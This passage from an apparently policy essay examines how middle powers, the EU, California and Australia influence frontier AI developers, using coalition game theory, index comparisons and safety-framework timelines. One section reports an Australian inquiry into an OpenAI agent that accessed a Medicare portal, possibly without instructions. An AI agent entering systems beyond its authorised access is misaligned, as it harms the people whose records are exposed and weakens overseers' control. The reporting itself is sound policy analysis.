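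A smaller request, without a threat, would be more realistic. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers build up physical industries that powerful AI will need, such as semiconductors and robotics, and ask for more transparency about American models. Chatham House suggests trading specialised supplies for guaranteed access to advanced models. A supplier could also ask for safety test results. The United States might agree in order to keep a reliable partner, but it would be very unlikely to let the supplier decide which models American companies may train.

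Countries can also lose leverage when foreign buyers acquire their AI companies. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom. Chatham House wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers of important AI companies.

### Would a coalition hold together?

A superpower can easily punish a single country, so many proposals rely on groups. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit to buying industrial AI from one another for infrastructure such as hospitals, railways and power grids. The aim is to have alternatives if a superpower restricts access, rather than to regulate frontier developers. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens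 of billions.

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that want to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), have a much more confrontational plan. Middle powers would sign a treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building it. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.

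Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the treaty. If a country went ahead with dangerous research, they would respond together with sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence. Each new member is meant to add to the economic pressure on countries outside, until even a superpower would prefer to join.

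Leicht praises the plan as an honest account of what it would take to stop the superpowers, which he says includes threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But he considers it politically impossible because it would require countries with different interests to commit everything, with no way to withdraw, while each could gain a great deal by defecting. Rather than defeat the whole coalition, the United States could try to win over members individually, offering one cheaper chips and another lower tariffs.

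An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a coalition of eight countries can win a concession worth 100 to each member, but only if all eight hold firm. Each member that holds firm loses 20 to American retaliation, whether or not the coalition succeeds. A member that leaves avoids this loss and gets a private deal worth 30.

A country that is certain its partners will stay should stay too, because staying is then worth 80 and leaving is worth 30. But if it thinks the other seven decide independently and each has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that all seven stay is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Staying is then worth about 48 − 20, or 28, which is slightly less than the 30 from leaving. In a coalition of four, the chance that the other three stay would be 73%, and staying would be worth 53. If the four main chip suppliers were enough to win the concession, they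 would be easier to keep together than a large alliance.

Adding spare members creates a different temptation. If nine countries join and only eight have to hold firm, a member that trusts the other eight to do so can leave, take the private deal and still benefit from the concession.

The treaty could include a penalty for leaving. In the example with eight countries, a penalty worth 10 would reduce the value of leaving to 20, making it better to stay. But the remaining members would have to impose that penalty on a friendly country with American backing, which would probably do them some harm too.

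The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence could work without every country joining, provided its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have many of the factories, but American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The argument therefore supports a coalition that includes the United States much more strongly than one that opposes it.

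The United States is already building its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain for AI. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'*, the Netherlands had also joined by January 2026, and Taiwan had attended some discussions as a guest. All four chip suppliers are therefore at least loosely connected to it.

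Membership of Pax Silica could make an independent coalition harder to form. Brookings describes a letter that the US State Department drafted to tell countries they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters reported the draft in August. The likely target is a Chinese-led AI organisation that began in July with 29 members, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers. It isn't known whether the State Department sent the letter.

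Less ambitious cooperation would avoid much of the defection problem. If Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom shared reports of AI incidents, each would benefit from the reports it received even if a fourth country dropped out. The three countries could also ask AI suppliers for the same test results. Such a group couldn't stop a superpower from training a model, but the United States would have less reason to break it up.

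### What Australia can demand after an incident

A country has a stronger claim on a foreign developer when one of the developer's AI agents has reached that country's computers. In 2026 Australia began an inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Even without a general right to supervise American AI development, Australia can demand to know which records the agent opened or copied, what instructions it had, when OpenAI noticed, and whether the agent tried to enter other Australian systems.

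Australia's AI rules do little to help it get answers from developers. Schwab and colleagues found 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU. But the binding ones cover only particular sectors, and developers not covered by the EU's rules had no binding duty to report serious AI incidents to any of the twenty jurisdictions studied. Australia therefore has to rely mainly on older laws that apply to all kinds of companies.

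Australia's Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business there. The privacy commissioner can require a company to hand over documents and answer questions, and can ask a court for penalties of A$50 million or more in serious cases. But the Act protects personal information, so it would be less useful if the agent entered the portal without seeing anyone's records. Criminal law may be even less useful, because the basic offence of unauthorised access requires someone to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. That would be hard to prove if the agent acted without instructions.

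The legal power to make a demand doesn't guarantee that a foreign company will comply. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting Australians' photographs and delete the ones it had. A tribunal largely agreed in 2023 that the company had broken the law. In 2024 the regulator stopped pursuing the case without confirming that Clearview had complied. OpenAI has more reason to cooperate because it has many more Australian customers to lose.

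Australia could also require prompt incident reports and access to logs of agents' actions in future government contracts. That would help Australian officials, but it would affect the frontier only if OpenAI changed how it controls its agents everywhere. Even then, Australia might deserve little credit, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training over its agents' behaviour and California was suing it to obtain stronger controls. The inquiry could have more influence by establishing facts that OpenAI had not disclosed, which regulators in California and Brussels could use in their own cases.

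## How can a jurisdiction's influence be measured?

If OpenAI tightens its control over its agents next year, regulators in Australia, California and Brussels could all claim some of the credit. Dividing the credit fairly would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without each of them. The best-known rankings of countries on AI don't estimate this.

### What country rankings count

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists the groups as research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Private investment, AI legislation and journal articles about AI all count towards the score. The Stanford team chose the default weights, but users can change them. *The Global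 AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer release with data up to 2024 and a streamlined set of indicators.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. For the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators to answer the question "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Earlier editions measured only how ready a government was to use AI in public services. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the last two editions, and the broader question may explain part of the rise. The researchers think China's rank is still too low because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. They replaced the December 2025 version a month later because some scores and rankings were wrong.

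The Global Index on Responsible AI is mostly about rights. Its first edition graded countries on human rights, responsible AI governance and the capacity for it, and considered non-state groups as well as governments, according to *Responsible AI. 2024* (2024). The second edition came out in July 2026 and covers 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance says more than 150 researchers gathered and checked the evidence for it. The main finding, in the Center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, is that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and tools needed to enforce them.

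Anyone who combines many indicators into one score has to decide how much each should count. Suppose country X scores 90 for research and investment and 40 for safety rules, while country Y scores 60 and 80.

| Weight on research and investment | Weight on safety rules | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 75 | 66 |
| 40% | 60% | 60 | 72 |

X leads in the top row and Y in the bottom one, although nothing has changed in either country.

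Real countries can also change order from one index to another. Nigeria came 38th in the 2026 responsible AI index, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, and Jordan came 49th, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*. Iida and colleagues instead put Jordan ahead, at 63rd to Nigeria's 70th. Their own scores could produce either order, depending on which are averaged. Nigeria does better than Jordan on policy capacity and governance but far worse on the government's own use of AI. Averaging only the first two would put Nigeria almost ten points ahead.

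None of these rankings directly measures influence on frontier developers. The closest-sounding measure, Oxford Insights' "policy capacity" score, is higher for governments that have a national vision for AI, fund it and cooperate internationally. Egypt and Serbia score the full 100, while the United States scores 92.5. Yet an American order took two frontier models off the market in one evening, and there is no sign that Egypt or Serbia could do the same. Taiwan ranks only 31st overall, despite its importance to the chip supply.

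Oxford Insights ranks countries, so California and the European Union don't appear in its list. In a count of AI laws, Chile would gain points if it copied the AI Act, but a measure of influence should give some of the credit to the EU.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

Another approach is to look for signs of a law's influence in what companies publish. The largest attempt is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. The researchers sampled more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, favoured large companies within each sector, and aimed for roughly 60% from developed markets. A language model read each company's public reports and policies and recorded an answer only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct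 their own entries.

Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. (One page gives 28.7%, but the text beside it says that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, which fits only the lower figure.) Of that 13%, 53% cited the EU AI Act and 12% cited the next most popular named framework, a voluntary one from the American standards agency NIST. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari's Euronews article about the same data, adds that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

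"Nearly half" sounds like a lot, but it is nearly half of a small group:

- 13% of 2,972 companies is about 386 with a framework.
- 53% of those is about 205 that cite the Act.
- 47% of those is about 96 that cite it from outside the EU.

That is about 3% of the sample. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 91 to 102.

The rest of the 205, about 109 companies, have their headquarters in the EU. The sample contains 676 companies from Europe excluding the United Kingdom, a few of them Swiss or Norwegian, so at least about 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4% of companies from elsewhere. Hajdari's regional shares imply rates of around 6% in North America and 2% in Asia. Nearly 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act are in information technology. The Foundation seems right to describe the effect as "not yet broad-based"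 but concentrated where companies have the strongest commercial reasons to comply.

It is much less clear that these companies cite the Act voluntarily. Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half of the companies citing it have no legal obligation to follow it. That can't be inferred from where their headquarters are because, as the article later explains, the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU or whose outputs affect people there. An American company that screens job applicants in Germany may cite the Act because it has to. A citation by an American hospital chain with no European patients would be much better evidence of voluntary spread, but counting companies by headquarters treats the two alike.

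Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, insists on separating four ways EU law can have effects abroad, which AI World summarises as direct application to foreign companies, voluntary adoption by companies, copying by legislatures, and inclusion in international standards. The figure of 96 companies mixes direct application with voluntary adoption in unknown proportions.

The sample also isn't designed to study frontier developers. It includes hundreds of mining companies, utilities and property firms, many of which probably buy their AI from other companies. We can't learn how OpenAI trains its models from whether a property firm cites the Act.

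Citing a law also doesn't show that a company follows it. Only 12.4% of the whole sample reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times on the same data, argues that "influence is not the same as impact" and that whether people can challenge harmful decisions matters more than whether companies mention the Act in their policies.

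### Traces in privacy policies

A study of language-model developers found even less sign of the Act. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They used a program to match the sentences in each new version with the most similar ones in the previous version, which identified 3,463 additions, deletions and changes. Two of the researchers sorted these by subject. The team compared the dates of the changes with those of 18 events, including product launches and actions by regulators.

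Tao and colleagues found only "faint traces" of the AI Act. Mistral, the one EU company in the sample, was the only developer to name the Act, and did so in a supplementary document. The GDPR had left many more traces. Developers cited its articles and used its vocabulary, and several replaced "personal information" with the European term "personal data".

Some of the changes came soon after regulators acted against a particular company. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over alleged breaches of the GDPR. A month later, OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for using people's data, along with notices on model training and children. In August 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, xAI's model. Nearly three months later, xAI added a section for Europe. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had no visible effect on these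 documents, probably because it mostly addressed federal agencies.

The study provides little evidence about whether the AI Act has changed how developers test their models. It examined privacy policies, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern other documents, such as safety assessments and summaries of training data. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission made its first formal requests a year later. If companies mainly react to enforcement, August 2025 was too early to look for the Act's effects.

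The researchers caution that matching dates show correlation, not causation. They excluded the main privacy policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI, and used only supplementary documents from those two companies.

The sentence-by-sentence comparison also shows a problem with counting mentions of laws. OpenAI renamed its section on "California privacy rights" and replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law" so that one text could cover several states. Someone searching for the act's name would conclude that California had lost influence, even though OpenAI still had to obey the same law.

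Companies also borrow from each other. xAI's explanation of how it uses ratings of its chatbot's answers closely resembles one Anthropic published 19 months earlier, and Alibaba's policy has a similar passage. If Anthropic had written its version to satisfy a European regulator, the EU would have influenced a Chinese company's policy without that company citing European law.

### Copies in other countries' laws

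Few legislatures have copied the AI Act. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and both bills had stalled. Canada's lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in late 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, but industry opposition had already weakened some of its provisions. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the Act, though analysts doubt the country has the means to enforce them. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland have chosen lighter approaches.

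The number of laws counted as modeled on the EU's AI Act depends on how closely a law has to resemble it. South Korea's AI law uses the EU's language of "risk" and "transparency", so a researcher using a loose standard might include it. But it doesn't require outside audits before launch, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, while the AI Act's can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but this is weak evidence that the EU persuaded it, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and takes on most of the EU's market rules.

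Similar wording can also come from a common source. Two countries may both divide AI systems by risk because their drafters read the same OECD report. Arbitrary details, such as the dollar and casualty figures that the American federal draft shares with SB 53, are much better evidence of copying.

Bologa attributes the lack of copies partly to the Act's complexity and the cost of meeting its requirements before launch. She thinks a serious AI accident could still make other governments want a ready-made law. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicts that the Act will have limited influence on other lawmakers, but says it is too early for firm empirical conclusions. Counting copied laws would also miss a government that studied the Act and deliberately did the opposite, even though the EU would have influenced its law.

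### Who caused the safety frameworks?

Developers' published safety frameworks are better evidence of a jurisdiction's influence on frontier AI. Several governments now want credit for them, and a timeline shows how hard it is to divide that credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
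| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI publishes a draft |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework and stops tracking persuasion as a risk under it |
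| 10 July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice comes out |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin, and xAI publishes a finished framework |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its framework |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for complying with SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

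The main frameworks are older than both the Code and SB 53, so neither can explain why frameworks exist. Anthropic's first framework came out almost two years before the Code. Companies may have been trying to head off regulation in general, and some had already made safety promises to Biden in July 2023.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Three had done so before Seoul, and most of the others published in February 2025, when the deadline fell. It's hard to think of another reason so many companies would have finished the same kind of document in the same few weeks. Meta might well have published something eventually, if only because its competitors had, so the pledge may have affected when it published more than whether it did. Several signatories missed the deadline and faced no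 penalty.

South Korea and the United Kingdom, two middle powers, hosted the Seoul summit together and deserve some credit for the timing of the commitments made there. They deserve less credit for the content, because Anthropic had already put the central idea into practice in its own policy, which was that a company should decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable and what it would do on reaching them. The two governments mainly helped to spread that idea.

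#### Comparing versions

A change to a developer's framework can be evidence of a particular law's influence if only that law requires the change. Google signed the Code, and about ten weeks after the Code was published, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, a risk that the Code covers and SB 53 doesn't. The framework isn't limited to models sold in Europe, so this change is one of the better candidates for a Brussels effect on a frontier developer.

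Still, Google DeepMind had been studying manipulation for some time and presented the addition as a result of that research. OpenAI would be a better test of the EU's influence, because it had stopped tracking persuasion under its framework three months before the Code, saying that it would handle the problem through other policies. If OpenAI put manipulation back after signing the Code, it would be reversing a recent decision, which would be harder to explain without the EU's influence.

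Anthropic wrote its December 2025 document to comply with SB 53 and said so, which makes the document easy to attribute to that law. But this doesn't show whether the law changed the company's daily work.

Researchers comparing versions should also look for promises that get weaker. Tao and colleagues noticed that OpenAI removed "may" from a sentence about aggregating data in its European privacy policy, which made the sentence a firm statement, and later put the word back. The same method would work on safety frameworks. Now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, repeated changes from "will" to "may" would be evidence that SB 53 had an influence its supporters didn't want.

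#### Comparing companies

Versions change for many reasons at once, so it helps to compare companies that a rule affected with one that it didn't affect, or affected less. Meta refused to sign the Code, which makes it an obvious comparison for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Suppose a researcher turns the Code into a checklist of 40 measures. Before the Code, the average signatory's framework contains 22 of them and Meta's contains 16. A year later, the signatories average 30 and Meta has 21. The best estimate of the effect of signing is three measures, which is the eight that the signatories added minus the five that Meta added without signing. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all the companies equally, such as SB 53 or a frightening new cyberattack.

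The numbers are invented, and a real comparison would have serious problems. The control group would be only one company, Meta. Companies also choose whether to sign the Code, and those already planning to improve may be the most likely to sign, which would exaggerate the Code's effect. But the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signed. If the Act caused some of Meta's five additions, the estimate of three understates the EU's total influence.

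Differences between the laws provide other comparisons. If a developer does a full safety assessment of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's, it can't be doing so because SB 53 requires it. The EU also gives older models a later deadline, so if a developer treated its newer models much more carefully than older ones on sale at the same time, the Act would be a plausible reason. However, developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and newer models are usually more dangerous, which could also explain the extra care.

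#### Comparing markets

A researcher could also test whether a developer treats customers differently in different places. She could ask a chatbot the same thousand dangerous questions through accounts in Paris, São Paulo and Tokyo and compare how often it refuses. She could also compare release dates and terms of use across these places.

If the chatbot refused 95% of the questions in Paris and 80% elsewhere, European rules would probably be changing its behaviour in Europe without protecting anyone in Brazil or Japan. Identical refusal rates could mean either that the developer had extended a European safeguard to everyone or that it would have built the same safeguard without an EU law. To tell these apart, the researcher would need results from before the rule, and preferably evidence that the developer had been planning something else.

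#### When several laws require the same thing

California, New York and the EU all require frontier developers to have a safety framework, or soon will. Measuring each law's influence by what would change without it would therefore give none of them credit, because the other two would still require a framework.

In 1954, the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power by imagining that the voters join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one gets the credit.

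This method also works for the earlier example of three countries, in which developers submit to an outside test if country A requires it or if B and C both do. The countries can pass their laws in six possible orders. A's law triggers the testing in four of them, B's in one (when C comes first and B second) and C's in one (when B comes first and C second). A therefore gets two-thirds of the credit, while B and C get a sixth each.

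This is a sensible way to share credit, but it requires knowing what developers would do under every combination of laws, which is the hardest question to answer. We know this in the example, but nobody knows it for real safety frameworks, and a company's own guess may be biased. The method also treats every order of passing the laws as equally likely, whereas real laws pass in one particular order, and later ones may be copied from the first.

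### From a mention to a changed model

People care about how developers train and release their models, and some kinds of evidence show this more directly than others. The table lists them from least to most direct.

| Evidence | Example | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A company mentions a law | About 96 companies outside the EU cite the AI Act | It may have to comply, or may not follow the law at all |
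| A developer publishes a document for a law | Anthropic's framework for SB 53 | The document may describe what it already did |
| A developer changes a specific commitment | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Its own research may be the reason |
| A developer changes its procedures | It gives outside evaluators more time, or guards its weights better | Outsiders can rarely see this |
| A developer changes a model or a release | Anthropic switches off two models after an American order | It may have had other reasons |

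Changes near the bottom of the table matter more, but they aren't necessarily easier to attribute to a jurisdiction. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 were large changes in how it developed models, yet there is no good public evidence that any government caused them. Anthropic clearly wrote its SB 53 framework because of the law, but the framework may have almost no effect on its models. Good evidence of influence needs both a change that matters and a convincing link to the law.

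The American order of June 2026 is an unusually clear case of influence, since Anthropic complied within hours while objecting publicly, and put Fable 5 back on sale once the government withdrew the order. The fixes that followed British and American testing are probably the next clearest case.

Most influence is slower and less visible than a sudden order, so better evidence will probably have to come from inside the companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could uncover emails or minutes showing why the company chose one safeguard over another. The Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they changed after the summer's break-ins, and it could also ask what prompted each change and when the company first planned it. The date would be useful because a company can credit a law with something it had already decided to do.

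Developers' own explanations also need some caution, because a company that wants to look cooperative may give a regulator too much credit, while one fighting a law in court may deny that the law improved anything. Documents from before the dispute are more trustworthy. They may also be the only evidence when a law prevents something, since a model that a developer quietly decides not to release leaves no product to test and no revised policy to compare.

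## How can policy work at home be compared with work abroad?

People outside the United States often wonder whether they must move there to affect AI policy. Writing from Latin America, lamparita (2026) asked this in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* and noted that many of the influential positions require US citizenship. Foundations face a similar choice about where to spend their money.

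The most influential government isn't always the best choice, because one more person may make very little difference there.

### A simple model

One way to compare the options is to estimate the expected value of each:

Expected value = (change in probability × yearly effect × years) − expected harm from backlash

- The change in probability is the difference that the work makes to the chance that a government adopts a policy. If a bill has a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 32% chance with it, the change is two percentage points. Someone who takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled changes very little, however important the job is.
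- The yearly effect is how much the policy changes what frontier developers do in a year, compared with what they would have done without it. A strict law that nobody enforces has a small effect.
- The years are how long that difference lasts. The count stops when a government repeals the policy, when new technology makes it irrelevant, or when developers would have made the same change anyway.
- The expected harm from backlash is the chance that the work provokes a hostile reaction, multiplied by the damage the reaction would do. For example, a campaign might turn a political party against AI safety or bring trade penalties on the country that adopts a rule.

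Suppose a Portuguese engineer has three job offers. She could work at a think tank in Washington on a federal law requiring outside tests, at a non-profit in Brussels on a stricter EU testing measure, or for her own government in Lisbon on a national testing programme. The numbers below are invented, with the yearly effect of the federal law set at 100.

| | Washington | Brussels | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
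| Change in probability | 0.2 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Yearly effect on developers | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| Years | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected gain | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm from backlash | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected value | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Her work would have the greatest expected effect in Brussels. The federal law would have almost seven times the effect of the EU measure, but her work in Brussels is ten times as likely to change the outcome. Lisbon ranks last, even though she would probably see more results there than in either of the other cities.

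The Washington job would need an expected gain of 1.6 before backlash to match the Brussels job's 1.4. Each percentage point added to the federal law's chance of passing is worth 5, so she would have to raise that chance by 0.32 percentage points, instead of 0.2, to break even.

These figures depend on the Commission enforcing the EU measure. If there is a 50% chance that it won't, and an unenforced measure has a yearly effect of 3 instead of 15, the expected effect falls to 9 and the two jobs are worth the same.

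Timing can matter even more. Legislators are usually open to a big change for only a short time, perhaps after an election or while they are considering a bill. If the EU settles the measure's text before she arrives, she might add only 0.5 points to the chance of a change. If the federal bill fails, her work in Washington might add only 0.05 points.

| Situation | Washington | Brussels | Change in probability at which Washington matches Brussels |
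|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.32 points |
| EU enforcement fails half the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 points |
| The EU's window closes | 0.8 | 0.28 | About 0.10 points |
| The federal window closes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.32 points |

If the opportunity to shape EU policy ends, the job in Lisbon is also worth more than the one in Brussels. If the opportunity to shape federal policy ends, a slightly larger risk of backlash would make the work in Washington worse than doing nothing.

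Success in one place can also affect the chances of success in another. If the EU measure made Congress one percentage point more likely to pass its law, the Brussels job would gain 0.1. If it made Congress one percentage point less likely to act, because members disliked copying Europe, the job would lose 0.1.

Nobody can tell a 0.2-point change in a law's chances from a 0.32-point change, so the model can't rank two jobs this close together. It is more useful for finding which facts would change the answer. In this example, she would learn more from asking whether the Commission will enforce the measure than from deciding whether the American law is worth 100 or 120.

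The model also leaves out risk. The engineer would have a 99.8% chance of making no difference to whether the federal law passes. A foundation with a hundred such grants can accept those odds more easily than a person with one career, although the grants would be less valuable if they all paid for similar work on the same bill.

### The argument over working in the EU

People connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with careers and donations, have debated since at least 2020 whether Europeans should work on AI policy in Brussels or Washington. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, written anonymously by a European that year, argued for Washington because the American government was likely to have more influence over leading developers than the EU, had more relevant jobs, and would probably keep AI on its national security agenda for a long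 time.

The anonymous post acknowledged that far fewer people worked on the question in Europe. It said the balance might shift toward Europe if, a few years later, hundreds of people from the movement were working on American policy and only a handful were working in Europe.

By 2022 the arguments for and against focusing on the EU were more developed. Supporters pointed mostly to its market, the timing of the AI Act, the shortage of people working on it, and the fact that Europeans can work there without immigrating. Critics argued that the EU had no leading developers, had little say over military AI, and might pass laws too late. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, a 2022 post, collects reasons for taking the EU seriously but says it was probably getting enough attention already.

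#### Market reach and timing

The argument from market reach looked speculative in 2022 because nobody knew whether the AI Act would cover general-purpose models. The Act now covers them, and the Commission can fine their developers. This strengthens the argument, but there is still little evidence that the Act has changed how developers train models outside Europe. Leicht's objection that the EU would back down under American pressure also remains untested.

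People disagreed about timing even while the Act was under negotiation. The anonymous author was too pessimistic in expecting the EU's window to close soon and the next major law to follow only 10 to 20 years later, as had happened with privacy. Legislators were still adding duties for general-purpose models in 2023, the Code of Practice followed in 2025, and the EU amended the Act in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force.

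However, the work in Brussels has changed since 2022, when someone who went there could try to get a new duty into the law. Someone who goes now is more likely to work on what an existing duty means and whether a company has met it. The Commission was recruiting for the AI Office's safety unit until 8 September 2026, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. For a European who can evaluate models, that is probably a better opportunity than most available in 2022.

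People in national jobs can also influence EU law. Civil servants from the member states negotiate the details of bills in working groups of the Council, which represents national governments. The engineer in Lisbon might therefore have more effect on the EU's next AI law than people would expect from her job title.

#### How neglected is the work?

In early 2022, about five people in the effective altruism movement worked full time on EU AI governance, according to an estimate from within the movement. That figure is now out of date. The AI Office's safety unit alone is several times that size, though probably few of its officials have any connection to the movement.

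The old argument that a newcomer would be one of the first half-dozen people is therefore much weaker. The Office's duties have grown too, so it could still be short of people. A better question now is whether a particular post would otherwise stay empty or go to someone much less suitable.

American policy has also attracted more people. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says the federal government is likely the world's most consequential regulator of AI. It also says that state jobs are less competitive and that states act much faster. For an American, working in Sacramento or Albany is therefore a serious alternative to working in Washington, provided Congress doesn't override state laws.

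#### The missing developers

The EU did poorly on the 2022 lists of AI companies. Of 30 of the world's best-funded AI start-ups, 16 were American, nine Chinese and three British, and none was from the EU. Another list included ten EU projects among 74 that aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. But those EU projects were tiny compared with OpenAI and DeepMind, and the list is a poor guide to which projects matter today.

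The main point has held up because the leading companies are still American and Chinese, although France's Mistral has since become a significant developer. This doesn't refute the argument from market reach, which was about foreign companies selling in Europe.

Some critics worried that EU rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because Chinese companies depended less on European customers. The Commission has now sent questions to some Chinese developers, so it isn't applying the rules only to American companies. But a Chinese developer that cares little about its European sales has less reason to answer properly.

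#### Military AI and short timelines

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so people working on the Act would have very little influence if governments moved the most advanced development into secret military programmes. That hasn't happened so far. The American government is more involved than it was in 2022, through classified tests and disputes over military use, but the leading models still come from companies that want to sell to the public.

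Critics argued that if decisive advances came within about five years, a new EU law would not have time to change much. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. This supports the critics' argument about new laws, but the Act's rules can now be enforced, so someone who expects very rapid progress could reasonably work on enforcing them.

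Anyone who expects rapid progress also has reason to be wary of American plans that take a decade to produce results. But someone who already has the right passport, contacts and experience in Washington could be useful when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### What a foreigner can and can't do

Only US citizens and nationals can normally hold jobs in the competitive service, which covers most of the federal civil service, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply*. An agency may make a rare exception when it can't find a qualified citizen, unless another law forbids it.

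Even a non-citizen hired under an exception may not gain influence over policy. A Department of Commerce personnel bulletin from fiscal year 2007 bars non-citizens from posts with significant authority over planning or policy formulation. If that rule still stands, it matters a lot for frontier AI, because the department houses both the federal testing body and the office that controls chip exports.

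Permanent residents have somewhat better chances. According to Harvard Law School, they can hold paid federal jobs, but agencies strongly prefer citizens unless a candidate has a hard-to-find skill. 80,000 Hours adds that some congressional jobs are open to green card holders and that many think tanks hire foreigners.

*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* estimates that becoming an American citizen takes about six to ten years. An immigrant first needs an employer willing to sponsor a visa, and many of the relevant jobs also require a security clearance.

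Suppose the Portuguese engineer could raise the federal law's chance by a full percentage point if she became a citizen and joined the government. With the same invented figures, that job would be worth 4.8, compared with 1.4 for the one in Brussels. But she would have to wait eight years. Not counting what she does in the meantime, the plan beats Brussels only if the decision has at least a 29% chance of still being open when she gets there.

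#### Knowing the people and the place

Someone who can legally work in policy abroad still needs contacts to do the job well. 80,000 Hours notes that politicians rely heavily on people they trust and often make decisions in informal conversations. It says that 20 to 30 introductory coffee chats are not unusual for someone entering a new part of Washington policy. A foreigner can arrange these chats too, but a local may already have worked on a campaign with a legislator's chief adviser.

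Most of these contacts lose their value in another country. The anonymous European says a strong network in Berlin helps much less with getting a job in Washington than with getting another in Berlin. Research transfers more easily. A good test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon works as well in Brussels as in Washington, so a researcher can stay at home and still give foreign officials something they need.

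#### Foreign-influence rules

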